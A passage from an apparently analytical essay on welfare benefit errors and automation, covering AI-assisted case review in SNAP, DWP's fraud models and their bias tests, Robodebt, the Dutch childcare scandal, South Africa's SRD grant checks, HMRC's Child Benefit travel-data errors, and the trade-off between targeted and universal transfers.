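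In the second method, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a caseworker entering monthly wages of $1,200 when the payslips show $2,100. The third method combines the first two. Reviewers check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

| Assumption | Risk scores | AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each check | 10 minutes per part of a case | 5 minutes per flag |
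| Chance of flagging an error visible in the file | Does not apply | 80% |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | Does not apply | 80% |
| Chance that a reviewer corrects an error | 50% | 80% |

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Combined review brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. In the 25 where both combined review and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median. These costs cover reviewers' time but not building the AI system.

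The simulation created its flags by taking errors that auditors had already recorded, randomly dropping some and adding false ones. It did not run a language model on any case files. The 80% rates are assumptions, so the study shows what AI could be worth if it worked about that well.

The sevenfold difference also depends heavily on how long ordinary checks take. The simulation allows twenty minutes per case, but in a state whose experience Chohlas-Wood used as a rough guide, experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in less than five. Halving the simulated time cut the ratio from about 7 to 3.5, and at that state's pace it might be below 2. Faster checks may miss more errors, but the ratio would also fall, to 2.8, if ordinary reviewers corrected 80% of errors instead of 50%. Combined review was still cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative tested, so that finding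 is more reliable than the sevenfold figure.

The important assumption that 80% of flags are right never changed. Suppose 100 cases in 1,000 contain a visible error. The AI system flags 80 of them, along with 20 correct cases. Reviewers spend 500 minutes on the flags and correct 64 errors, which is about 8 minutes per correction. If the system instead wrongly flagged 10% of the 900 correct cases, there would be 170 flags, and reviewers would need about 13 minutes per correction. That might still be worthwhile for the state, but 90 families with correct claims could face delays or requests for more documents.

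The biggest problem is information missing from the file, which a better language model would not solve. If an applicant never mentions a second job, the file usually contains no trace of it, so the simulation assumes that AI can't flag the error. When the detection rate for visible errors rose from 80% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that AI flags alone could bring below 6% rose only from 19 to 21. It rose to 27 when the system could also detect unreported and withheld information. A system that only read claimants' files would also miss much of the fraud in Universal Credit, which mostly involves undeclared earnings, partners and savings.

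The same rates give a rough idea of whether AI checks could replace a simpler rule. In the earlier example of a million cases, the office got about 146,000 wrong under the eight-condition rule. If every mistake left a trace, AI flags and human reviewers together would correct 64% of them and leave about 53,000. Checking the flags would take about 12,000 hours, but fewer appeals would cut the total work from about 127,000 hours to 65,000. This would be a large saving for a government determined to keep all eight conditions, but the three-condition rule needed only 6,530 hours and produced 6,000 wrong decisions without any AI.

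### What states have bought

States are already buying such systems. Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89% in 2025, and the state is spending $37.5 million to reduce it, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026). If the rate doesn't fall, the state could have to pay about $300 million. Its Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) uses AI and written rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. Blake reports that the state reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors.

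This is less than $9 per review, or about 13 minutes of a reviewer's time at the simulation's assumed $40 an hour. The figure may understate the benefit if the same errors would have recurred every month. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, so outsiders can't compare that rate with the simulation's 80%.

Nevada spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS that scores possible errors by risk. SAS says the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same software for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for a machine-learning system, although seven members of Congress objected that the technology was relatively unproven. Officials in Michigan,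 Nevada and West Virginia say staff will still make the decisions.

Critics mainly worry about what happens to applicants when the software is wrong. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates are concerned about the lack of evidence of safeguards. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch wants to know whether MiCARA makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with people whose first language isn't English. It also worries about using AI where a state has an incentive to deny benefits, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). These questions are more pressing because the state's earlier unemployment system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

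The error rate strengthens the worry about incentives because it covers only payments, and the government measures wrongful denials separately. If an official can't tell whether a family's income is low enough, approving the claim could raise the error rate that determines the state's bill, but refusing it could not. A state could therefore improve its rate by becoming too strict, even if its AI system only suggested that someone check a claim again.

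Falling enrolment doesn't prove that this is happening. SNAP enrolment in Michigan has dropped by 167,000 since the summer of 2025, but *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (Rahman, 2026) describes new work requirements and paperwork that would reduce enrolment without any AI. As with PIP, finding out would require fresh decisions on a random sample of refused claims.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

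In Britain, DWP's machine-learning models look mainly for claimants who may be giving false information, whereas the American simulation looks largely for officials' mistakes before a payment goes out. A parliamentary committee has told DWP to take official error as seriously as claimants' errors and fraud, according to Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*.

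DWP rechecks Universal Credit claims through a programme called Targeted Case Review. An agent asks the claimant for evidence, which is normally due within two weeks, and then interviews them by telephone. DWP may suspend payments to someone who misses the deadline. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were wrong, compared with the 24% DWP had expected.

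DWP's random sample for its annual statistics also found errors in 24% of claims. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from the targeted reviews, because DWP counts any error of 10p or more in the random sample but looks for larger errors in the targeted reviews. The two figures therefore do not show whether targeting helps, or how well machine learning works, since DWP chose these claims with simple rules or at random.

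DWP's reviews show how expensive checking a complicated benefit can be. Each agent completed about one review a day. From 2022–23 to 2024–25, DWP spent around £358 million on 1.15 million reviews, or about £310 per review and £1,500 for each wrong claim found. It estimates that the programme saved £581 million, including future overpayments it prevented, or about £1.60 for every pound spent. Schofield, DWP's most senior official, has said the department initially expected £7.

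Better targeting could greatly reduce the number of reviews DWP needs. It completed 924,000 in 2024–25, and about 740,000 people with correct claims had to go through one. If a model raised the share of wrong claims among those selected from 20% to 40%, DWP could find as many wrong claims with half the reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model for this purpose and that staff would make all the decisions.

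A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between groups protected by equality law. The minister answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures for different groups. But an agent who suspects fraud during a case review passes the claim to investigators, so if a model chose the claim for review, it would have indirectly influenced who came under investigation.

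The best evidence on bias comes from an older model that DWP has used since May 2022. It scores requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment, and sends risky ones to a caseworker. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) found it about three times as effective as random selection at identifying risky requests. Legitimate requests that it flagged typically took one day longer to pay.

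The direct savings have been small. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had identified, which saved less than £5 million, according to Schofield (2025) in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*. DWP couldn't tell the National Audit Office what the model had cost, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analysis. DWP's wider controls may have stopped some fraudsters from applying, but nobody can say how much the model contributed to that.

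DWP also compared how often the model flagged different groups with how often caseworkers confirmed the flags. The model flagged people aged 45 and over more often than those aged 35 to 44, but caseworkers confirmed a smaller share of the older group's flags. This is good evidence that the model works worse for older people. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, but caseworkers rejected a similar share of the flagged requests in both groups. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the same pattern could appear if more of the foreign nationals' requests were fraudulent. DWP said it would retrain the model to try to reduce both differences.

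Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could test, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered optional questions about matters such as race and disability. An earlier internal analysis had found differences related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. All these comparisons treat the caseworker's decision as correct, so they could miss a bias that caseworkers shared with the model.

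### Who checks the checking system

DWP mostly does its own checks on the model. Neil Couling, a senior official there, promised MPs that analysts outside the teams running its models would oversee the fairness tests, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. These analysts would still work for DWP, whose savings depend partly on the models. DWP initially kept its 2024 results private because it thought publishing them would help fraudsters. It published a detailed analysis only in July 2025, after repeated pressure from Parliament.

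IMA (2026), a British watchdog for the rights of European citizens, visited DWP and was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor, but it couldn't publish the details because they were classified. A model that leaves out nationality could still produce the difference that DWP measured by using other facts that are more common among foreign nationals, such as a short work history in Britain.

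Fraud checks that depend on secrecy have a disadvantage compared with a simple rule. A government can publish the rule for a flat payment because people gain little by knowing it. If it published everything that makes a claim look suspicious, some fraudsters would change their claims to avoid detection.

DWP mixes flagged requests with a randomly chosen control group and doesn't tell caseworkers which are which, so they can't simply defer to the model's score, as reviewers often do. The control group also gives DWP some information about fraud that the model misses.

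Any office that uses AI to look for errors also needs to check a sample of the cases the AI doesn't flag. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 cases are wrong, and an AI system flags 8,000 cases, of which 6,400 are wrong. An office that checked only the flagged cases would find that 80% of the flags were right, but it would miss the other 3,600 wrong cases, about 3.9% of those without flags. To estimate this share to within one percentage point, auditors would need to check about 1,400 unflagged cases thoroughly.

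SNAP is well placed to check AI decisions because it already audits a random sample of cases every month. But a state would weaken these audits if it let the same AI system help with them, because the system could miss the same errors twice. A similar problem arises when one AI system decides claims and another checks them. If the first gets 5% of cases wrong and the second independently misses a fifth of those errors, 1% of cases remain wrong. If both use the same underlying model and the second misses four-fifths of the errors because it misreads the rules in the same way, 4% remain wrong. The checker might score very well on ordinary test cases in both situations.

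### Whether cheap checking leads to more conditions

If AI makes conditions cheaper to check, legislators may add more of them. There seems to be no direct study of whether AI has had this effect on benefits. In *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010), the law professor Lawrence Zelenak made a similar argument about American income tax. Congress once had to consider whether ordinary people could do the calculations by hand, and tax software weakened that restraint.

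The British Winter Fuel Payment gives some support to the idea. Ministers defended recovering the payment through tax partly on the grounds that checking incomes first would have required major changes to DWP's systems. If an AI system could have established each household's income and savings cheaply, that argument would have been much weaker.

But legislators also add conditions when checking is expensive. The American law that will charge states for SNAP errors also required more recipients to work, volunteer or train. Congress gave states more facts to check and raised the penalty for getting them wrong. It did not have to pay most of the extra administrative cost, which suggests that cheaper checks have less effect on legislators' decisions when someone else does the checking.

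A legislature could cancel out the gains in accuracy by adding more conditions. In the earlier example, five hard conditions, each judged wrongly 3% of the time, made about 14% of cases wrong. If AI and human reviewers corrected 64% of the mistakes, each condition would be judged wrongly about 1.1% of the time. By this rough calculation, a programme could then have fourteen such conditions before the share of wrong cases returned to 14%.

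Claimants would be worse off than before, because they would have to understand fourteen conditions and supply evidence for each. The National Audit Office points out that the complexity of British benefits confuses both claimants and the officials who process their information. AI could help claimants fill in the forms, but they would still have to remember to report every change that affected one of the fourteen conditions.

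## Finding and repairing mistakes

Some wrong decisions get past every check, whether people or AI do the checking. Somebody then has to notice the mistake, work out what should have happened and pay the right amount. Claimants are often the first to notice, because they know that a payment is missing or that they don't owe a debt. They may not know what caused the mistake, or that thousands of other people have the same problem.

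### Scattered errors and systemic faults

A scattered error affects one person, as when an official misreads a payslip. If 10,000 people each have a different such error, and each error takes eight hours to correct (the figure used earlier for an appeal), the office needs 80,000 hours to correct them all.

Suppose one wrong line of code affects 10,000 people. Finding and fixing it might take 400 hours, and the office can then recalculate every payment overnight. If 5% of the cases have complications that take eight hours each to resolve, the total is 4,400 hours.

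Although a systemic fault is cheaper to repair, it may do a lot of harm first. It can start for everyone on the same day, and the staff who answer the first complaints may treat each one as an isolated case. If a fault takes £50 a month from a million people and nobody recognises it for six months, they lose £300 million in total. Random audits can shorten the delay, but only if reviewers know the right answer.

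Correcting a whole batch also requires records that show who lost money and how much. HMRC lacks these records for the earlier years of its State Pension mistake, so it can't correct those years automatically. Years of care missing from National Insurance records are even harder to correct. The gaps have a common cause, but each carer has a different family history, so officials may have to reconstruct the missing years one person at a time.

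### Robodebt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what people earn each fortnight. Officials had long compared claimants' reported earnings with annual tax office figures, and could ask employers for payslips if the two didn't match. From 2015 the government automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software sent people requests to explain mismatches online. If they didn't supply their fortnightly earnings, it spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

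Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 of fortnightly earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. The worker's annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
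|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |

The software would therefore calculate a debt of A$5,850, although every payment had been correct. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim these benefits because their earnings have changed.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously had to show that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. Under the scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with years-old payslips from employers that no longer existed.

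People could appeal to an independent tribunal, and by 2017 some of its members were ruling that averaging did not prove a debt. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, reports that the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of these debts. Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal, says the government "gamed" it. The government generally accepted defeat at the tribunal's first level, where decisions were not published. It thus avoided a ruling that would have affected everyone else, and it kept using the formula after losing individual cases.

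The government kept using the formula until people took it to court. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. A royal commission later published evidence of what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

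Refunding the debts was much easier than checking them would have been. Averaging was not a valid basis for any of them, so the government didn't have to work out what each person had really earned. Some people who had been overpaid presumably got refunds too.

Robodebt's formula was simple enough that anyone with one claimant's payslips and a copy of the law could have shown what was wrong with it. According to the royal commission, government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the legislation. The formula's simplicity didn't help while the people in charge were unwilling to act on the fault.

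The formula's simplicity didn't help most claimants either, because they couldn't see how it was applied. Carney describes claimants receiving debt calculations as printouts full of acronyms, which even tribunal members had to decipher. By contrast, officials in a Swedish student support programme explained differences in income to students and let them correct wrong information immediately.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

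Working parents in the Netherlands can get an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The amount depends on their income, and the tax authority usually paid it to them in advance and checked it later. Parents had to show that they had paid their own share of the bill. If they couldn't prove they had paid part of that share, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The allowance covers €10,000 and the parent must pay the other €2,000, but can prove only €1,500 of that share, perhaps because of a lost receipt. If the authority had reduced the allowance in proportion to the proven costs, it would have recovered about €417. Under the all-or-nothing approach it used, it would have recovered the full €10,000.

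The tax authority said that the law gave it no choice. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reduce the allowance proportionally. Before that ruling, a parent could appeal to the Council and still lose, because it read the law as harshly as the tax authority did.

Software contributed to the harm. The authority used a risk model to choose applications for closer checks, and the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But most of the financial damage came from the recovery rule, which turned a small gap in someone's paperwork into a debt of thousands of euros. Officials also refused affordable repayment plans to many parents whom they considered seriously at fault.

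As in Australia, someone inside the government identified the problem years before it stopped. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Its managers did not act on the advice. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out, so they could not learn what they were supposed to have done. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

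The government then offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, whatever that parent had lost. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 people who had applied. The flat sum let officials pay many people without first calculating their losses, though some must have received more than they lost. Parents who lost more can claim further compensation, but this requires an individual assessment, and the loss of a home or a marriage is much harder to value than an unpaid allowance. Thousands of parents were still waiting for an assessment in 2025.

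The scandal also strengthened the case for paying for childcare regardless of parents' income. Dutch governments first promised this for 2025, then postponed it to 2027, and as of 2025 planned to begin in 2029. The government would pay providers 96% of the cost up to a maximum hourly rate. Parents would pay the rest, including anything a provider charged above the maximum.

This would remove two causes of the scandal. A change in the parents' income would no longer create a debt, and parents would not receive money the tax authority might later demand back. An office would still have to check employment, because the plan is limited to parents who work, with some exceptions such as study. It would also have to check the hours providers claimed for. Mistakes about those hours would mostly affect businesses, which are better able than families to keep records and survive a dispute.

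### South Africa's automated grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who had lost their income in the pandemic. It pays R370 a month, and applicants must have an income of no more than R624 a month. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) puts the number of recipients at about 8 million.

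Applicants for a social grant fill in a form online. Software then looks for them in government records, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and checks how much money has entered their bank account that month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else. An unemployed woman whose neighbour sent her R700 to buy groceries for him could therefore lose her grant for the month.

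The bank test compares one number with one limit, so it is about as simple as a means test can be, and it is easy to automate and recompute. But the number includes a lot of money that nobody would ordinarily call income.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge Twala (2025) noted that both sides accepted that the government records were unreliable. For example, people stay on the student-aid or unemployment insurance lists after they stop receiving anything. The government argued that applicants should get their records corrected. Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

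Estimates of how many people the checks wrongly exclude are rough. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 research report, based partly on conversations with officials, that suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that their lawyer told the appeal hearing in August 2026 that the rate might be as high as 33%. Neither figure comes from reassessing a random sample of claims.

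Approvals also fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations made applications online-only and gave the bank check priority over the other records. This drop doesn't measure the software's effect alone, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. After a legal challenge, the government raised the limit to R624.

The appeals process did little to correct these mistakes. Applicants had 90 days to appeal online, but the regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not supplied with the application, and the application form had no place for extra documents. So the woman with her neighbour's grocery money could not have sent the tribunal a note from him. Roberts reports the lawyer's claim that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail. Many of those appeals may be hopeless, but because the tribunal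 mostly looks at the same data again, most would be expected to fail even if the original decisions were often wrong.

In January 2025 Twala ruled that the online-only rule, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence were all unconstitutional. Twala held that income means money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments. The regulation said that an appellant "may not" submit new evidence, and Twala removed the ban by deleting the "not". The government had already conceded that the appeals process was too narrow.

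Twala also criticised the regulations for letting officials decide, without an adequate rule, what to do when the bank's information conflicted with the databases. The court therefore objected both to software that ignored people's circumstances and to giving officials too much freedom.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer said that replacing the automated process with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", as GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports. He accepted that outdated data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. The workload is a real concern, since a million appeals a month, at only 20 minutes each, would occupy about 2,100 full-time staff. But the government could avoid many of those appeals if it stopped refusing people based on records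 it knows are out of date.

Damons reported on 25 November 2026 that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before finalising a permanent income support policy. More than four years after the 2022 regulations took effect, the people they wrongly excluded still have no general remedy.

### Child Benefit and the missing return flights

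Child Benefit is close to universal in Britain, but families must live in the country to qualify, and HMRC often doesn't know when they leave. In 2024 HMRC began a pilot that used airline data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC changed its checks when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. In the pilot, experienced staff had first looked at payroll records and dropped anyone who appeared to be working in Britain. Those staff were not available for the expansion, so HMRC used temporary staff. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

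Two other changes made matters worse. HMRC began sending everyone who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page form with 73 questions instead of one with 14 questions. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the expansion had started.

HMRC stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then gave the family a month to prove that they lived in Britain. It asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. A family with two children lost about £43 a week while they collected these documents.

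| | Pilot, 2024 | Expansion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Not entitled | 54% | 38% |
| Cleared by payroll records | 13% | 22% |
| Otherwise confirmed as entitled | 34% | 37% |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

The airline data recorded what passengers intended to do, and many had changed their plans. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other families had flown out and come home by ferry or train. People in Northern Ireland often returned through Dublin and crossed the land border, where nobody recorded them. In some cases, the child had been born after the family supposedly emigrated.

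Families, journalists and members of parliament exposed the fault. HMRC received 403 calls about the scheme in the week beginning 22 September and 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October, but its general count of Child Benefit complaints did not rise. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* reports that The Detail and the Guardian had revealed the suspensions. HMRC knew by about the middle of October that something was wrong, but it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

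The repair was quick once it started. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check, and had restored 5,327 families' payments as a batch by mid-November. It let other families confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. By mid-November it had completed 76% of the enquiries into families who turned out to be entitled, rising to 93% by the end of December. It backdated the payments but paid a total of only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

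HMRC had more trouble counting its mistakes. Its chief executive told MPs in November that it had restored more than 3,600 payments, but in January Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported 17,000. HMRC then found errors in its records. In March it said that 13,700 families had been entitled to the benefit, 9,600 had not, and about 500 cases were still open, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The National Audit Office's figures for April put the number of entitled families at 14,156, but they use a different count for some cases that HMRC later reopened.

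Faster repair probably let some ineligible families keep their payments. If the cases in the expansion had been as strong as those in the pilot, about 12,800 families would have been ineligible, compared with the 9,010 that HMRC confirmed. HMRC attributes the gap to accepting people's word by telephone. The longer period of travel data may also have brought in weaker cases, so the difference of about 3,800 is a high estimate of how many ineligible families kept their payments.

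### New Zealand's missed winter payments

New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment has an even simpler rule. From May to the start of October, single people without dependent children get NZ$20.46 a week, and couples and people with dependent children get NZ$31.82. Anyone on the public pension normally gets it automatically, whatever their income.

Thousands of pensioners missed a nearly universal seasonal payment in 2026, according to *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), a statement from the Public Service Association, the main public-sector union. A single pensioner who missed the whole season would have lost about NZ$450. The union blames job cuts, which it has an interest in doing, but does not explain how staffing caused the missed payments, who discovered them or when the pensioners got their money. The case is therefore good evidence that such a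 payment can fail for thousands of people, but only weak evidence of what caused the failure.

The rule should at least make such a fault easy to repair. The ministry can compare its list of pensioners with its list of winter payments to find those who were not paid. It would have to exclude people who had declined the money, were spending a long time abroad or lived in subsidised residential care, and could then pay the rest without asking them for anything.

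The union describes a second failure, in benefits with more conditions. After parliament hurried through a law change in 2025, the ministry was overwhelmed with paperwork and wrongly suspended some people's payments. The prime minister and the responsible minister had said no benefits were cut, but the broadcaster RNZ reported that this was wrong. People did this processing, so automated decisions didn't cause the mistakes. Repairing them would mean finding and checking each person's form in the backlog.

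### Why some repairs took weeks and others took years

Most of the British families had their payments back within about three months of losing them, whereas Robodebt ran for years after people began to challenge it. These few cases became notorious because they went badly, so they can't show how often each kind of programme fails. They are more useful for comparing what helped or delayed repairs.

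A simple formula makes mistakes easier to repair only if it uses the facts that the law requires. In Britain, the simple entitlement to Child Benefit helped because HMRC disputed only one fact, which many families could settle in a telephone call, and nobody had to reconstruct their earnings or their share of a childcare bill. Child Benefit also reaches families of every kind, which probably helped to get the attention of newspapers and parliament so quickly. The calculations behind Robodebt and the South African bank check were also simple, but they replaced the fact that the law required with one that was easier to obtain, and people then had to prove the original fact themselves.

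In most of these cases, the burden of proof mattered more than the simplicity of the rules. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, officials acted on incomplete evidence and left claimants to disprove it. In South Africa, claimants were not allowed to disprove it.

The British figures suggest that HMRC could have kept paying families for one more month while it waited for replies, at little cost. Even if all 9,010 ineligible families had two children and HMRC never recovered the money, the extra payments would have cost about £1.7 million, compared with the £60 million HMRC estimates the expansion saved. Some 14,000 entitled families could have kept receiving payments while they answered. HMRC adopted this approach in March 2026 and now suspends payments only if a family doesn't reply within a month.

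An agency can keep paying people during an enquiry without accepting weaker evidence at the end of it. HMRC had to accept people's word by telephone partly because it had already stopped their money and needed to restore it quickly. If it had kept paying, it would have had more time to ask for bank statements or tickets, and might have caught more of the families who had left.

Records also made a large difference. Payroll data that HMRC already held cleared more than a fifth of the British families whose payments were suspended. Dutch parents had trouble defending themselves because the tax authority held the files they needed. An office that acts on data about someone should therefore show that person what it has, and search its own records before asking for more. This is easier when a payment depends on few facts, because there are fewer records to search and explain.

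Staff also need the power to correct the software's output. Carney contrasts Australia's tool for classifying jobseekers, which caseworkers can rarely override, with similar tools in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, where caseworkers have the final say. In Ontario, caseworkers devised complicated ways around software that had taken over their decisions. This let them use some of their own judgement again, but an inspector would struggle to follow decisions made this way.

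In the British case, HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. But the temporary staff lacked the training to look at the most useful record, so they had the formal power to disagree with the travel data but little basis for doing so. A better arrangement would let any trained member of staff restore a payment immediately and record the reason, while requiring stronger evidence and a second opinion to stop one. A sudden increase in one recorded reason, such as cancelled flights, would then point managers to a systemic fault.

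Somebody must also have the authority to stop the whole process. HMRC had no single official responsible for the Child Benefit scheme, and staff decided in a workshop to drop the payroll check. Australian tribunal members could cancel individual debts but not the formula that produced them. Robodebt could have ended in 2017 if the law had required the government, whenever it lost such a case, either to appeal or to look for everyone in the same position.

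## Fairness and cost

An office can pay a benefit accurately and correct its mistakes quickly while most of the money goes to people who don't need it. Whether this is unfair depends on the kind of fairness meant. Economists call treating people in the same position alike horizontal equity, and giving more to people who need more vertical equity. A flat universal payment achieves horizontal equity, because two equally poor people always get the same amount. It does less for vertical equity, although £20 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A means test is meant to achieve vertical equity, but it fails on horizontal equity whenever one person is wrongly refused and another who is equally poor is paid.

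### One budget spent three ways

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 200 of them poor, and £20,000 to give away. With a perfect means test, the town would pay only the poor residents. With a more realistic one, it might miss 50 of them and pay 80 others by mistake, so 230 people would share the money.

| | People paid | Payment each | Average per poor resident | Poor residents who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
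| Perfect targeting | 200 | £100 | £100 | 0 |
| Targeting with errors | 230 | about £87 | about £65 | 50 |
| Universal payment | 1,000 | £20 | £20 | 0 |

The universal payment reaches everyone, but £16,000 of the £20,000 goes to people who aren't poor. Even with its errors, the means test gives poor residents more than three times as much on average. Savings on administration would close little of this gap. If dropping the means test freed another 5% of the budget, each resident would get £21 instead of £20.

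A bigger budget could close the gap. A universal payment of £65 would cost about £65,000. One of £100 would cost £100,000, five times the original budget, because one resident in five is poor. If 65% of residents were poor, paying everyone the full amount would cost about 1.5 times as much as paying only the poor.

The town could also recover the money from the 800 better-off residents through tax. If it paid everyone £100 and recovered the full £100 from each of them, the net cost would be £20,000, the same as under perfect targeting. If it recovered only 90% of what it paid them, it could pay everyone about £71 for the same net cost. Poor residents would still do better than under the means test with errors, and nobody would be missed. The universal payment remains better for poor residents as long as the town recovers more than about 87%.

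Many countries can't recover nearly that much. If the tax office could reach only 200 of the 800 better-off residents, and each repaid just their own payment, the town could afford £25 a head.

### Indonesia and Peru

*Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (Hanna and Olken, 2018) compares the two approaches using survey data from Indonesia and Peru. Neither government knows what most people earn, so both use a proxy means test. Officials record things they can see, such as what a family's roof is made of or whether the family owns a refrigerator, and a formula uses them to predict how much the household spends per person.

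The surveys covered 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru, and recorded their actual spending as well as these visible signs. Hanna and Olken fitted a formula to half the households in each country, using 82 variables in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, then tested it on the other half. The programmes they modelled were meant for roughly the poorest third. Reaching 80% of those households also meant accepting 22% to 31% of the households that were not supposed to qualify. Better prediction methods, including machine learning, can reduce these errors, but a government must still choose between missing more poor households and paying more households that should not qualify.

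Hanna and Olken then held each budget fixed and looked for the eligibility limit that did the most good. They assumed that an extra dollar is worth much more to a poor household, with its value falling to an eighth when a household's resources double. The best programme paid about 19% of people in Indonesia and 18% in Peru. It missed 58.2% of the intended households in Indonesia and 52.4% in Peru, but it could pay the rest far more than a universal programme could. Hanna and Olken conclude that even a rather badly targeted programme can do more good than a universal one.

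Dropping the means test would save little money. Targeting cost 0.8% of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7% in Peru. These figures cover the surveys and the database, but not the time households lose or the harm from wrong refusals.

The result depends on how poor the missed households are. If each poor resident of the town has £100 of other income and everyone else has £500, the means test with errors does more good than the universal payment, under the same method of valuing money. If poor residents have only £20 of other income, the universal payment does more good, because the 50 people the means test misses would have to live on £20. The two schemes do equal good when the poor have about £22 or £23. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide in a programme that people depend on for food.

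Two features of Indonesia and Peru also limit the comparison. Their governments update household data only about every three years, so real errors are probably larger than the simulated ones. Most workers (87.5% in Indonesia and 79% in Peru) also earn too little to pay income tax, so the government can't recover a universal payment from most of the people who don't need it. Britain and other countries with good payroll data could recover it much more easily.

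Targeting did badly on horizontal equity. When the programmes accepted 30–40% of households that were not supposed to qualify, a household got a different result from others with similar spending about 30% of the time in Indonesia and 20% in Peru.

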